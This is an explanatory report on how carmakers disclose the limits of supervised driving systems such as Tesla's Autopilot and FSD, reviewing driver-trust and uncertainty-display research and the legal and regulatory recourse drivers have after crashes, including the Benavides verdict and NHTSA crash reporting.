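Participants also had a visual search task on a screen during each drive. The researchers counted how often they completed it, assuming that drivers who expected trouble would leave it alone. Drivers given the correct list did less of the task when they reached situations the system might not handle, even before they had experienced a failure. Those given the idealised description cut back only after a failure had surprised them.

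Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, although they encountered the same system problems as everyone else. Among drivers given the idealised description, trust fell from drive to drive and didn't recover. Drivers who had read about imaginary problems trusted the system less at first, but their trust also grew. A carmaker that hides its system's limits may therefore gain trust only briefly.

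The groups were small, and people using cruise control have more reason to watch the road than people whose car also steers. Drivers who pause a side task can still crash, so the experiment is better evidence about attention than about safety.

In a follow-up on real roads, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, had 15 newcomers to adaptive cruise control drive the same route ten times over two months. All of them began by reading about the system in the owner's manual. Learning, trust and acceptance followed a power law:

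*y* = *an*^*b*

Here *n* is the number of drives, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of *n* changes *y* by the same percentage, whether from the first drive to the second or from the fifth to the tenth. The drivers' responses had largely settled after five drives, or about 3.5 hours, so information about the system's limits is probably most useful in the first few hours.

### Limits that drivers never read or soon forget

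A list can't help drivers who don't read it. Beggiato's on-road participants read the manual as part of the study, but ordinary owners can drive away without opening it. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2024), past research has found that drivers often misunderstand systems such as adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

Drivers who do read the list can forget it. In both of Beggiato's studies, limits that drivers never encountered tended to fade from their understanding of the system. In the simulator, people who had read about imaginary problems were already less cautious about them by the second drive.

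Forgetting an imaginary problem does no harm, but people could forget a real, rare one in the same way. In the invented car that fails on about 18% of trips in glare, a driver who makes 730 trips a year, 5% of them in glare, would see roughly seven of these failures a year and would probably remember the problem. If the same car also fails to stop for emergency vehicles in closed lanes, the driver might go years without encountering that problem and could easily have forgotten the warning by the time it happens.

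A correct manual can have little effect on the road. Suppose half of 100 owners read its list of limits, half of those remember a particular limit six months later, and half of those recognise the situation in time. The list would then help only 12 or 13 of the 100. These shares are invented for illustration.

Beggiato recommends periodic reminders on the car's screen. Reminders are a sensible response to forgetting, but his studies didn't test them. Drivers could also come to dismiss a reminder without reading it, especially if it appears every time they start the car.

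### Training that includes failures

Test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues suggest that even well-trained drivers may wait for the car to act, although a film or demonstration can show what a failure looks like more clearly than a manual can. Five of the 16 people who had only written instructions hit the obstacle (31%), compared with 16 of the 60 whose classroom training included videos of what a driver should do (27%). The difference is much too small to credit to the training. The comparison is also inexact because some of the trained drivers met a stationary car, while everyone with only written instructions met a bag of rubbish.

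The 16 people with written instructions had also experienced a failure earlier on the same drive. About 15 minutes before they reached the bag, the car drifted into the next lane, where it would stay for a while if the driver didn't steer back. Some of them still crashed later. They may have learned that the car could steer badly but not that it might fail to avoid an object. Training may therefore have to show each important kind of failure separately.

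*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) followed 54 of the test-track participants through the whole drive. Three patterns of behaviour before the obstacle appeared were associated with crashing. A car that could recognise these patterns might identify drivers who need stronger support than another explanation.

Training can still change some habits. In an experiment with supervised systems on public roads, driver training affected how engaged drivers were, independently of what the car could do. The measures included whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, but doing so didn't prevent crashes on the test track.

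In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers took over faster on their second attempt. This suggests that practising a takeover may help more than hearing about one, but it doesn't show how quickly drivers would respond to a different failure a year later.

### A live display of uncertainty

A live display can help with limits that drivers have forgotten or never learned. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested one in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*. In a simulator, 59 Swedish drivers used an automated car in snow. Some had a display of seven bars showing how well the car could currently drive itself, and the others did not.

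The drivers with the display took over faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road and reported less trust in the system. This is a good result for conditional automation but more worrying for a supervised system, because its driver has to keep watching the road even when the display shows all its bars full.

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a single symbol that showed when the automation was uncertain. Participants did other tasks in a simulator while the automation drove, and its reliability was high in some conditions and low in others. Drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision when the automation failed, knew more about the automation's fallibility, and were more aware of the situation. Unlike Helldin's participants, they trusted the automation more when it showed its uncertainty.

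A later simulator study, *Automation Transparency*, found that people adjusted where they looked as the displayed uncertainty changed. They were more aware of the situation before critical moments and took over more safely. But the visual display increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. A driver also has to look at the instrument panel to notice a change there.

More detail doesn't necessarily make a display better. In a related simulator study, drivers saw a display of the uncertainty of separate functions, such as steering and speed control. The display improved takeovers most among less experienced drivers, but interviews suggested that the extra workload reduced the benefits.

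Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee describe a display in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (2007) that continuously shows the distance to the vehicle ahead in seconds, the time to collision and how quickly the gap is changing. It lets drivers see the system approaching its limits instead of waiting for an alarm.

The simulator included heavy traffic, where the cruise control could not brake hard enough, and rain, which caused sensor failures. In traffic, drivers with the display were more likely to switch the system off before it reached its limit. They also braked faster and more consistently when it reached that limit, and none of them crashed. This is strong evidence for showing limits that a car can measure, such as its maximum braking, but weaker evidence for a display that has to detect a camera's failure to see something.

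Seppelt and Lee compared continuous feedback with separate warnings in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* (2019) and again argued for continuous feedback. The feedback doesn't have to be visual. In another simulator experiment, feedback through the steering wheel helped people recognise errors by an automated car. Drivers might notice this feedback while looking at the road, but a supervised car would have to make it clearly different from ordinary steering forces.

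### When the display shows high confidence

A display that makes drivers more careful when the car is uncertain may make them less careful when it seems confident. If *d* is the share of failures that the display flags, *h* the share of flagged failures that drivers catch, and *l* the share of unflagged failures they catch, the overall share they catch is:

*dh* + (1 − *d*)*l*

Suppose drivers catch 60% of failures without a display of the car's confidence. With the display, they catch 95% of the failures it flags but only 30% of the rest, because they look away when it shows high confidence. If the display flags 60% of failures, drivers catch 69% overall. If it flags only 30%, they catch about 50%, and the display makes them less safe. It has to flag about 46% of failures to match having no display.

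Nobody has published these figures for ordinary owners, but the calculation shows why a display that works in a simulator might be harmful in a real car. In a simulator, researchers can make the display respond to every failure they plan. A display in a real car that relied on the same detection software as FSD's visibility alerts might have reassured the drivers in the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

Reassuring messages create a similar risk. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* describes a simulator study in which 30 people heard different amounts of spoken information while doing another task. The most detailed messages described the situation and said either that no action was needed or that the driver had to take control. Supporting drivers' awareness increased their trust and improved their performance on the other task. That may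 be useful when the car can safely handle the situation, but a driver who hears "no action needed" before a silent failure may be less likely to catch it.

The safest display for a supervised car might therefore show when something is wrong without ever suggesting that the driver can stop watching. Even then, drivers may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. For backup systems that take control when the driver is distracted, some researchers have proposed going further and not telling drivers whether the backup is active. This might discourage drivers from relying on it, but it could also confuse them when the car intervenes.

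### Alerts that drivers ignore

If most alerts are false, drivers may stop responding to the real ones. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. For each student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms.

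Drivers would probably respond to a mostly false alarm more often than people did in the laboratory, because a crash does far more harm than a mistake in an experiment and looking up from a phone takes little effort. Drivers can also learn to respond to an alert because of what follows it, as Autopilot users did with attention reminders that escalated when ignored. If drivers did behave as people did in the laboratory, an alarm that was real 1 time in 100 would be nearly useless, however many failures it detected.

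Lees and Lee found that random false alarms from a collision-warning system reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while unnecessary alarms with an understandable cause did not. Drivers may therefore keep trusting glare warnings on sunny evenings even when the system handles the glare without failing.

Carmakers can make an alert less annoying by making it quieter, as Tesla did with "FSD Degraded", but drivers are then more likely to miss it.

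A graded display may avoid some of this trade-off. In one experiment that degraded what drivers could see, they performed better with a touch-based display that conveyed uncertain information than with one that signaled only when certainty was high. Participants also accepted the uncertain signals reasonably well. A faint early signal could prompt drivers to look up, with the loud alert reserved for situations where they have to act.

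### An explanation after a failure

Drivers can learn from an explanation which situations to be careful in, rather than just having a vague feeling that the system is unreliable. But an explanation may also make them too forgiving of the system.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students expected the aid to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why the aid might make mistakes.

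Students who were given the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted. The explanation corrected their overreaction to a good aid's mistakes, but it also made them too forgiving of a bad aid. A carmaker that explains a failure well could therefore persuade a driver to keep using a system they should switch off.

Drivers, unlike people looking at a photograph, also have to decide whether the aid is right while approaching a hazard. The closest driving evidence comes from *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015) by Jeashin Koo and colleagues, who tested spoken explanations just before a simulated car braked automatically. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as braking, drove poorly. Those who heard only why, such as an obstacle ahead, drove better. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. The car's actions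 were correct, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to explanations of its mistakes.

Some drivers in Beggiato's simulator learned from failures even when no one explained them. An explanation would be more useful where the cause is hard to see, as it was for the former Uber executive who couldn't tell what FSD had been doing before his car hit a wall. But the company can explain a failure only if it can work out the cause.

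Cars with conversational assistants may make the problem harder. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a review of research on conditional automation, Feng (2026) points out that a plausible explanation can change people's confidence without making the car more competent. After a failure, a good conversation could make them willing to use the system again before anyone has fixed the fault. Feng recommends judging such explanations by people's later choices about the function that failed, as well as by their immediate reactions. If FSD failed in glare, that would mean checking whether the driver switched it off in glare the following week.

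### What experiments outside driving suggest

Two recent experiments measured the effect of showing people where an AI model was weak. Neither involved driving, but they had larger samples than most of the simulator studies.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each person judged 40 more and learned after each one whether they had been right. Most participants also saw predictions from a model that was correct in 80% of cases. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw the model's overall accuracy, its confidence in each case or its accuracy for similar people.

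| Information | Average score |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

A person who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80%. On average, only people with information about the individual case did better. The overall figure made people follow the model more often, but it didn't help them tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

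The researchers had chosen the model's eight errors so that four came with low confidence and four with misleadingly high confidence. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing the model's accuracy for similar people reduced the odds of following a low-confidence error by about 45%, but raised the odds of following a high-confidence error by about 90%. Seeing the model's own confidence reduced the odds by 39% for low-confidence errors and nearly tripled them for high-confidence ones.

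Across all the model's errors combined, neither kind of information detectably changed how often people followed the model. People scored better mainly because they followed it more often when it was right. For a driver, that could mean fewer unnecessary takeovers but no fewer missed failures.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 people in the UK 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI model's estimate of whether the lesion was cancerous, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the estimate. Beforehand, some participants saw no examples, and others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. Another group also saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

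Showing people the model's fragility changed how they rated individual cases in some comparisons with the group that saw no examples, but not consistently. It made no reliable difference to their overall trust in the system once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance, while the introductory information added about 3%. People didn't get better at judging the model as they went through the cases.

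Unlike drivers, participants in these tasks considered one case at a time and couldn't be injured by a wrong answer. Behzad and colleagues' participants also learned the right answer after every case, while a driver may have hundreds of uneventful trips between failures. Ventura and colleagues collected ratings instead of measuring whether people followed the model. The risk from confident errors may carry over to driving because it doesn't depend on time pressure, but the effects will probably differ in size.

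### Is trust the wrong thing to measure?

Some designers treat greater trust as the goal. Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, argue that a car can increase trust by showing how it interprets the situation and what it is doing. More trust might encourage people to ride in a safe driverless car, but it might also encourage the driver of a supervised car to stop watching the road.

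Many researchers aim instead for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) defend measuring trust this way. They surveyed people about facial recognition and biometric payments, and treat complete trust as a possible warning sign. But they acknowledge that it is unclear how much a general willingness to trust affects what people do.

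Driving studies give mixed evidence on whether drivers' trust in a system affects what they do. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, exposed 26 people, some of them experienced users, to a failure of the system. Users' understanding of the system affected how they reacted, but their trust in it didn't. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, only people who reported high trust crashed, but the researchers asked about trust afterwards. In a French study of automated driving, people who started with more trust did more non-driving activities and watched the road less.

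Trust ratings can partly indicate how drivers behave, but they are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Helldin's uncertainty display lowered trust and Beller's raised it, yet both helped drivers respond to problems. A researcher with only the ratings might have concluded that one of the displays had failed. Feng also separates stated trust from whether people use a system, understand its limits or are ready to take over.

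In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) make the broader objection that calibrating trust reduces a decision to whether someone should accept a machine's answer. They argue that this works when a problem has known options and a correct answer, but not when people are still working out their options or what they want.

Their objection applies only partly to driving. There is a correct answer to whether a lorry was in the lane, so researchers can check whether a driver relied on the car when it was wrong. But a driver facing glare can also slow down, choose another road or wait until sunset. A disclosure that prompts one of these actions could prevent a crash without changing how much the driver trusts the system.

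A better test would compare drivers' behaviour in conditions the system handles badly and conditions it handles well. Suppose that before a disclosure, drivers use the system on 90% of trips, in both glare and clear conditions. If use then falls to 40% in glare but only to 85% in clear conditions, the disclosure has mostly worked as intended. If use falls to 50% in both, the disclosure has just put people off the system. Researchers would also have to record where drivers look and how well they take over, because some may sensibly keep the system on but watch more closely.

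### A useful disclosure for glare

The sample disclosure below is for a supervised system that relies on cameras. Its failure rates come from the invented car used earlier. A real disclosure would need rates measured for a particular software version and a clear definition of a failure.

| Part | What the driver reads | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Low sun ahead can stop the cameras detecting vehicles. | Good for attention: correctly informed cruise-control drivers cut back on a side task where limits were likely. |
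| How to recognise it | You are facing the sun and need to squint or lower the visor. | Indirect: drivers tolerate unnecessary warnings better when they can see the cause. Nobody has tested this cue. |
| Failure rate | The system fails on about 18 in 100 trips in glare, compared with 1 in 1,000 in clear conditions. | Indirect: accuracy for similar cases helped people predict incomes, but also made them follow more of the confident errors. |
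| Warning time | You may get no warning. Do not wait for an alert. | Good evidence that time affects takeovers, but none that reading this sentence makes drivers act sooner. |
| What to do | Switch the system off before you turn towards the sun. If glare catches you with it on, take over and slow down. The car may not brake for a vehicle ahead. | Partial: drivers with a continuous display switched cruise control off before it reached its limits. On the test track, instructions and training didn't prevent every crash. |

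The failure rate is given in numbers of trips because, as Behzad and colleagues note, people often struggle with probabilities. The last line describes what the car may fail to do, since some of the test-track drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it. Drivers have to slow down because the sun may dazzle them too.

The driver could read the full text before first using the system, then hear a short reminder about a minute before a bend that turns the car toward low sun. The system would use the sun's position to time the reminder. Someone who makes 730 trips a year, 5% of them in glare, would hear about 37 reminders a year if each of those trips triggered one. The timing and wording of the reminder are untested.

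A company could test the disclosure by giving it to a random half of a group of owners and comparing recordings of how the two halves drive over several months. If the disclosure raised the share of drivers who switched the system off in glare from 20% to 40%, about 80 drivers in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company could use the same recordings to check whether drivers also stopped using the system on clear days, and whether the effect faded by the end.

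## What recourse does a driver have after a failure?

After a crash in a supervised car, police, insurers and courts usually start by assuming that the human was driving. No general US rule moves responsibility to the carmaker just because the software was steering. The driver can still blame the software but needs evidence, and the carmaker holds most of it.

### Police and insurers

A driver whose supervised car breaks a traffic law can get a ticket or face criminal charges, as in an ordinary car. When a Tesla on Autopilot killed two people in California in 2019, prosecutors used the car's logs against the driver and didn't charge Tesla.

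Insurance is normally the quickest source of money because nobody has to prove what the software did. The driver's liability cover pays the people they injured, and collision cover, if they have it, pays for the car. But the claim goes on the driver's record and may raise their premium. When the former Uber executive's Tesla hit a wall with FSD on, the insurance report named him. The insurer can try to recover its money from the carmaker, but hiring software experts isn't worth the cost for minor damage.

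### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming this person protects the company and the reputation of its technology.

After the Uber crash in Tempe, the safety driver was the only person a court punished, though many people had helped cause the failure. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. She was partly to blame because she had been looking down, but Uber had programmed the delay that made the alert come so late.

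Carmakers reply that they warned drivers, who agreed to supervise. Tesla made this argument in 2016, after the driver of a Model S on Autopilot died in a collision with a lorry trailer. Tesla's statement, reproduced by Teslarati, said that drivers had to turn Autopilot on themselves and acknowledge that they must "maintain control and responsibility for your vehicle". The car repeated a reminder every time they engaged Autopilot. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that Tesla still tells regulators and courts it has repeatedly warned drivers to be ready to intervene. According to regulators cited in the same article, many Tesla drivers involved in accidents reported that the car gave no warning before behaving erratically.

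The reply that the driver agreed to watch the road is persuasive when the driver was asleep or playing a game. They knew they were supposed to watch and were able to. If carmakers paid for every crash of this kind, drivers would have even less reason to pay attention. The reply is much less persuasive when an attentive driver had half a second to react. Agreeing to watch doesn't make a driver react faster, and drivers can't learn from a general warning which failure to expect. Carmakers also know from decades of research that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, so they can foresee that many drivers will break the agreement.

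### Getting the data

A driver who wants to show that the software failed needs to know whether it was on, what it detected and what it did. Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. Under a US law passed in 2015, that data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. But the recorder doesn't have to store camera footage or why the software acted as it did.

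Tesla also collects data over the mobile network and may have video. After a fatal crash in Naples, Florida, in September 2026, the company told NHTSA that it had learned of the crash from its own data and had video, network data and the event data recorder, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida*. Owners can ask Tesla for their data, but some say they got only fragments and had to go to court for more.

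The company can cite the car's data publicly before the driver has seen it. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla announced that "the vehicle logs show that no action was taken". That was true and relevant, but the driver's inaction doesn't explain why the car steered towards a barrier.

A driver can improve their chances by saving any dashcam video, asking the company in writing to preserve its records, and asking the insurer not to scrap the car until an expert has examined it. In the best-known lawsuit over Autopilot, crucial evidence came from a chip in the wreck.

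### The Benavides case

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder with Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

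McGee settled separately with the victims' side, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that Tesla argued McGee was entirely at fault. His foot had been on the accelerator, which took the car far above the speed limit. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) describes one of the plaintiffs' replies, that Tesla hadn't designed Autopilot for surface streets and, after several fatal crashes, should have stopped people from turning it on there.

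When the plaintiffs asked for key evidence of how Autopilot had failed, Tesla said it didn't have it. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered the data from a chip in the crashed car. Tesla later said the data had been on its servers for years and that it had mistakenly failed to find it. The judge didn't find enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had tried to hide the data. Even if Tesla made an honest mistake, a family that couldn't afford a hacker might have lost the case because of it.

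In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums together are Tesla's third of about $129 million in total compensation. Punitive damages punish a defendant's conduct, so they don't have to match its share of the harm.

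Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In November, Tesla was still arguing that McGee's recklessness, rather than any defect, caused the crash (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, Curley, 2026). The victims' side argues that the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Curley, 2026). No ruling had appeared by early December 2026, so the verdict stands for now.

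Several outside groups support Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to what it describes as a new duty to adopt non-standard car features. That is a serious concern if a jury can call a car defective just because a rival's car has an extra safeguard. But Tesla had decided which roads Autopilot was meant for, so asking it to enforce that limit isn't the same as asking it to copy a rival.

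Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But Tesla's conduct could have been bad enough to deserve punishment even if McGee contributed more to the crash. Whether it was that bad is open to dispute.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would reduce the award only if the court applied it to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would cap punitive damages at about $128 million. If the court applied it to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the cap would be $387 million,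 far more than the jury awarded.

### What the verdict means for other drivers

The damages in Benavides went to bystanders. A driver who sues over their own injuries has a weaker case, because the jury may reduce the award by the driver's share of the blame.

Suppose an injured driver has losses of $1 million, and a jury assigns fault as it did in Benavides, 67% to the driver and 33% to the carmaker. In California the driver could recover $330,000. In Florida they would get nothing, because since 2023 the state has generally denied damages to people more than half responsible for their own injuries. A bystander hurt in the same crash could recover the carmaker's share in either state.

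The argument about surface streets will also help fewer drivers in future. Marquette points out that FSD is designed for a much broader range of conditions than Autopilot was, so a driver who uses it in town is using it as Tesla intended. That driver would have to show some other defect, such as software that failed to detect a stopped car or monitoring that let them fall asleep.

Tesla settled a series of other cases after the verdict, which suggests that some drivers and families with a credible lawsuit can now get money without a trial. But a settlement usually keeps the evidence private, so the next driver who sues has to gather it again.

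### The names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought its own case over Tesla's marketing. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that the names Tesla used had misled consumers. The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" "unambiguously false" and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to fix the problem first.

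Tesla was already using the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the department dropped the threatened suspension in February 2026. Jalopnik's *Driver Killed When Tesla Using 'Autopilot' Crashes Into Pond* reports that Autopilot on cars built before 2026 is now called "Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer". Tesla has gone to court to challenge the finding that it advertised falsely.

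The ruling doesn't pay anyone, and it came too late to change what owners had believed for years. Some buyers are suing Tesla as a group, saying its promises about self-driving deceived them. At the end of August 2026, Tesla asked another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to stop them from suing as a group. It argues that there is no proof every member saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The case concerns what people paid for, so a win for the buyers wouldn't compensate anyone for a crash.

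### Reporting a defect

A driver can report a suspected defect to NHTSA free of charge, without a lawyer and without having crashed. If reports suggest a pattern, the agency may investigate and eventually seek a recall, which entitles owners to a free repair.

Fairly few reports can start this process. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation based on 58 reported incidents of FSD running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. By December the agency had 62 complaints, Ott reports, and the investigation covered 2.9 million cars.

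Filing a report with NHTSA is a good way to protect other drivers, but the person who files it gets no compensation and may not find out what the agency learned. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the public page for NHTSA's separate inquiry into FSD in poor visibility had 55 documents, nearly all of which were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

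### When someone else is responsible

Other arrangements put more of the responsibility on the company, usually because the user is allowed to stop driving.

| Arrangement | When it applies | Who answers for the driving | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYD's promise | While the car parks itself, in China | BYD pays for the damage | Announced in July 2025 |
| Mercedes' Drive Pilot | While conditional automation is on and the driver follows its rules | Mercedes has said it accepts responsibility for faults in the system | On sale only in limited places |
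| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | While an authorised car drives itself | A company, not the person in the driving seat | Passed, but the full scheme isn't yet running |
| US robotaxis | Throughout the ride | Usually the operating company, under ordinary state law | In use |

BYD, a Chinese carmaker, promised to pay for crashes involving its self-parking feature without a claim on the driver's insurance. Parking crashes are relatively inexpensive to cover because the car moves slowly and most mistakes cause only minor damage, but the promise shows that a company can choose to take on this risk. BYD could withdraw the promise for future customers more easily than a legislature could repeal a law.

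A dispute over a crash involving Mercedes' Drive Pilot could depend largely on whether and when the car issued a takeover request, and Mercedes holds that data. Land Line reports that Drive Pilot was authorised only on certain roads in California and Nevada. Mercedes reportedly left it out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon, in early 2026, so few new buyers will get this limited protection.

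The UK law goes further by covering criminal as well as financial responsibility. If the government authorises a car to drive itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives while the feature is on. An authorised company answers to the regulator instead. The user must still respond when the car signals them to take over, and remains responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay people hurt by a car that was driving itself, including the user, without their having to investigate the software first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

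The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive itself when the government hasn't authorised it to. The driver of a supervised system gets no immunity. The government says it aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so British drivers can't rely on it yet.

A robotaxi rider is in a much better position than a supervising driver, because no one can accuse the rider of failing to brake. The rider can bring a claim against the operating company, although the app's terms may require private arbitration. A pedestrian hit by the car hasn't agreed to any terms and can sue. Either may still have to prove that someone was negligent or that the software was defective. Showing that a human driver ran a red light is often enough to prove negligence, and Koopman and Widen's proposal to treat the computer like a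 human driver would let victims use the same kind of proof against a self-driving car.

Robotaxi victims also depend on the company's data. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. It later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. If a company can mislead a regulator this way, a victim without access to the video has little chance of establishing the facts alone.

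### What carmakers must report after a crash

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving supervised systems and more advanced automation. It issued the current order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in April 2025. The order took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

A company must report a crash of a supervised car if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or set off an airbag. It must do so within five days of receiving notice of the crash. Until 2025 it had one day to report the most serious crashes, and also had to report crashes after which a supervised car needed towing. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to have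 staff available at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days.

This order doesn't require drivers to report crashes, but a driver who tells the carmaker about a reportable crash starts the company's five-day reporting period. This is because the order's definition of notice includes a customer's own account, even if the company hasn't verified it.

Without such an account, a company that collects little data may never hear of a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's supervised system. Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when investigators contacted it. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require companies that can monitor their cars to identify crashes themselves.

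### What Tesla removes from its reports

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the description of what happened. A driver trying to understand a crash would want these fields more than almost any others.

Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* finds that Tesla has withheld 99.9% of its crash descriptions, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially none. Tesla says that publishing them would cause it financial harm. Disclosing a software version could conceivably help a competitor, but disclosing that a car ran a stop sign seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret. Consumer Reports likewise argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

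Electrek also says that Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's reports on supervised systems. Tesla owners drive more miles with these systems on, and Tesla learns from its network data about crashes that another company might miss, so its large share of reports doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous.

The public reports still include the city, month, vehicle, time and speed, so Electrek has been matching them to fatal crashes in the local news. By mid-October 2026 it had listed nine such crashes. The public had heard of each one as an ordinary accident, with no mention of Autopilot or FSD.

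Three more followed in November, as Hill and Parkinson report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026). Together they killed seven people:

- On 31 May, a Model 3 hit an overturned lorry on Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, shortly before 4 a.m. It killed two of the car's passengers and a man who had stopped to help the lorry driver. Tesla reported a speed of 71 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*.
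- On 12 September, a Model Y left a road in El Dorado Hills, California, hit a tree and caught fire, killing three of the four people inside. Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* gives the reported speed as about 119 km/h (74 mph).
- On 30 September, a Model X left a road in Naples, hit a traffic light pole and rolled over, killing a passenger. Tesla reported a speed of 39 mph.

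In all three reports, Tesla confirmed from its own data that a supervised system had been engaged. The matches by Electrek, which is strongly critical of Tesla, can show only that the software was involved, not that it caused the crashes. The 30-second rule also covers crashes where the driver had already switched the system off, and the public reports don't specify whether it was Autopilot or FSD.

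Two earlier crashes show why the missing descriptions matter. In October 2025, two 2020 Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla reported that a supervised system was engaged and the car's speed was zero. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there. But TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* points out that the cars could have stopped because the drivers had fallen asleep or become ill and didn't respond.

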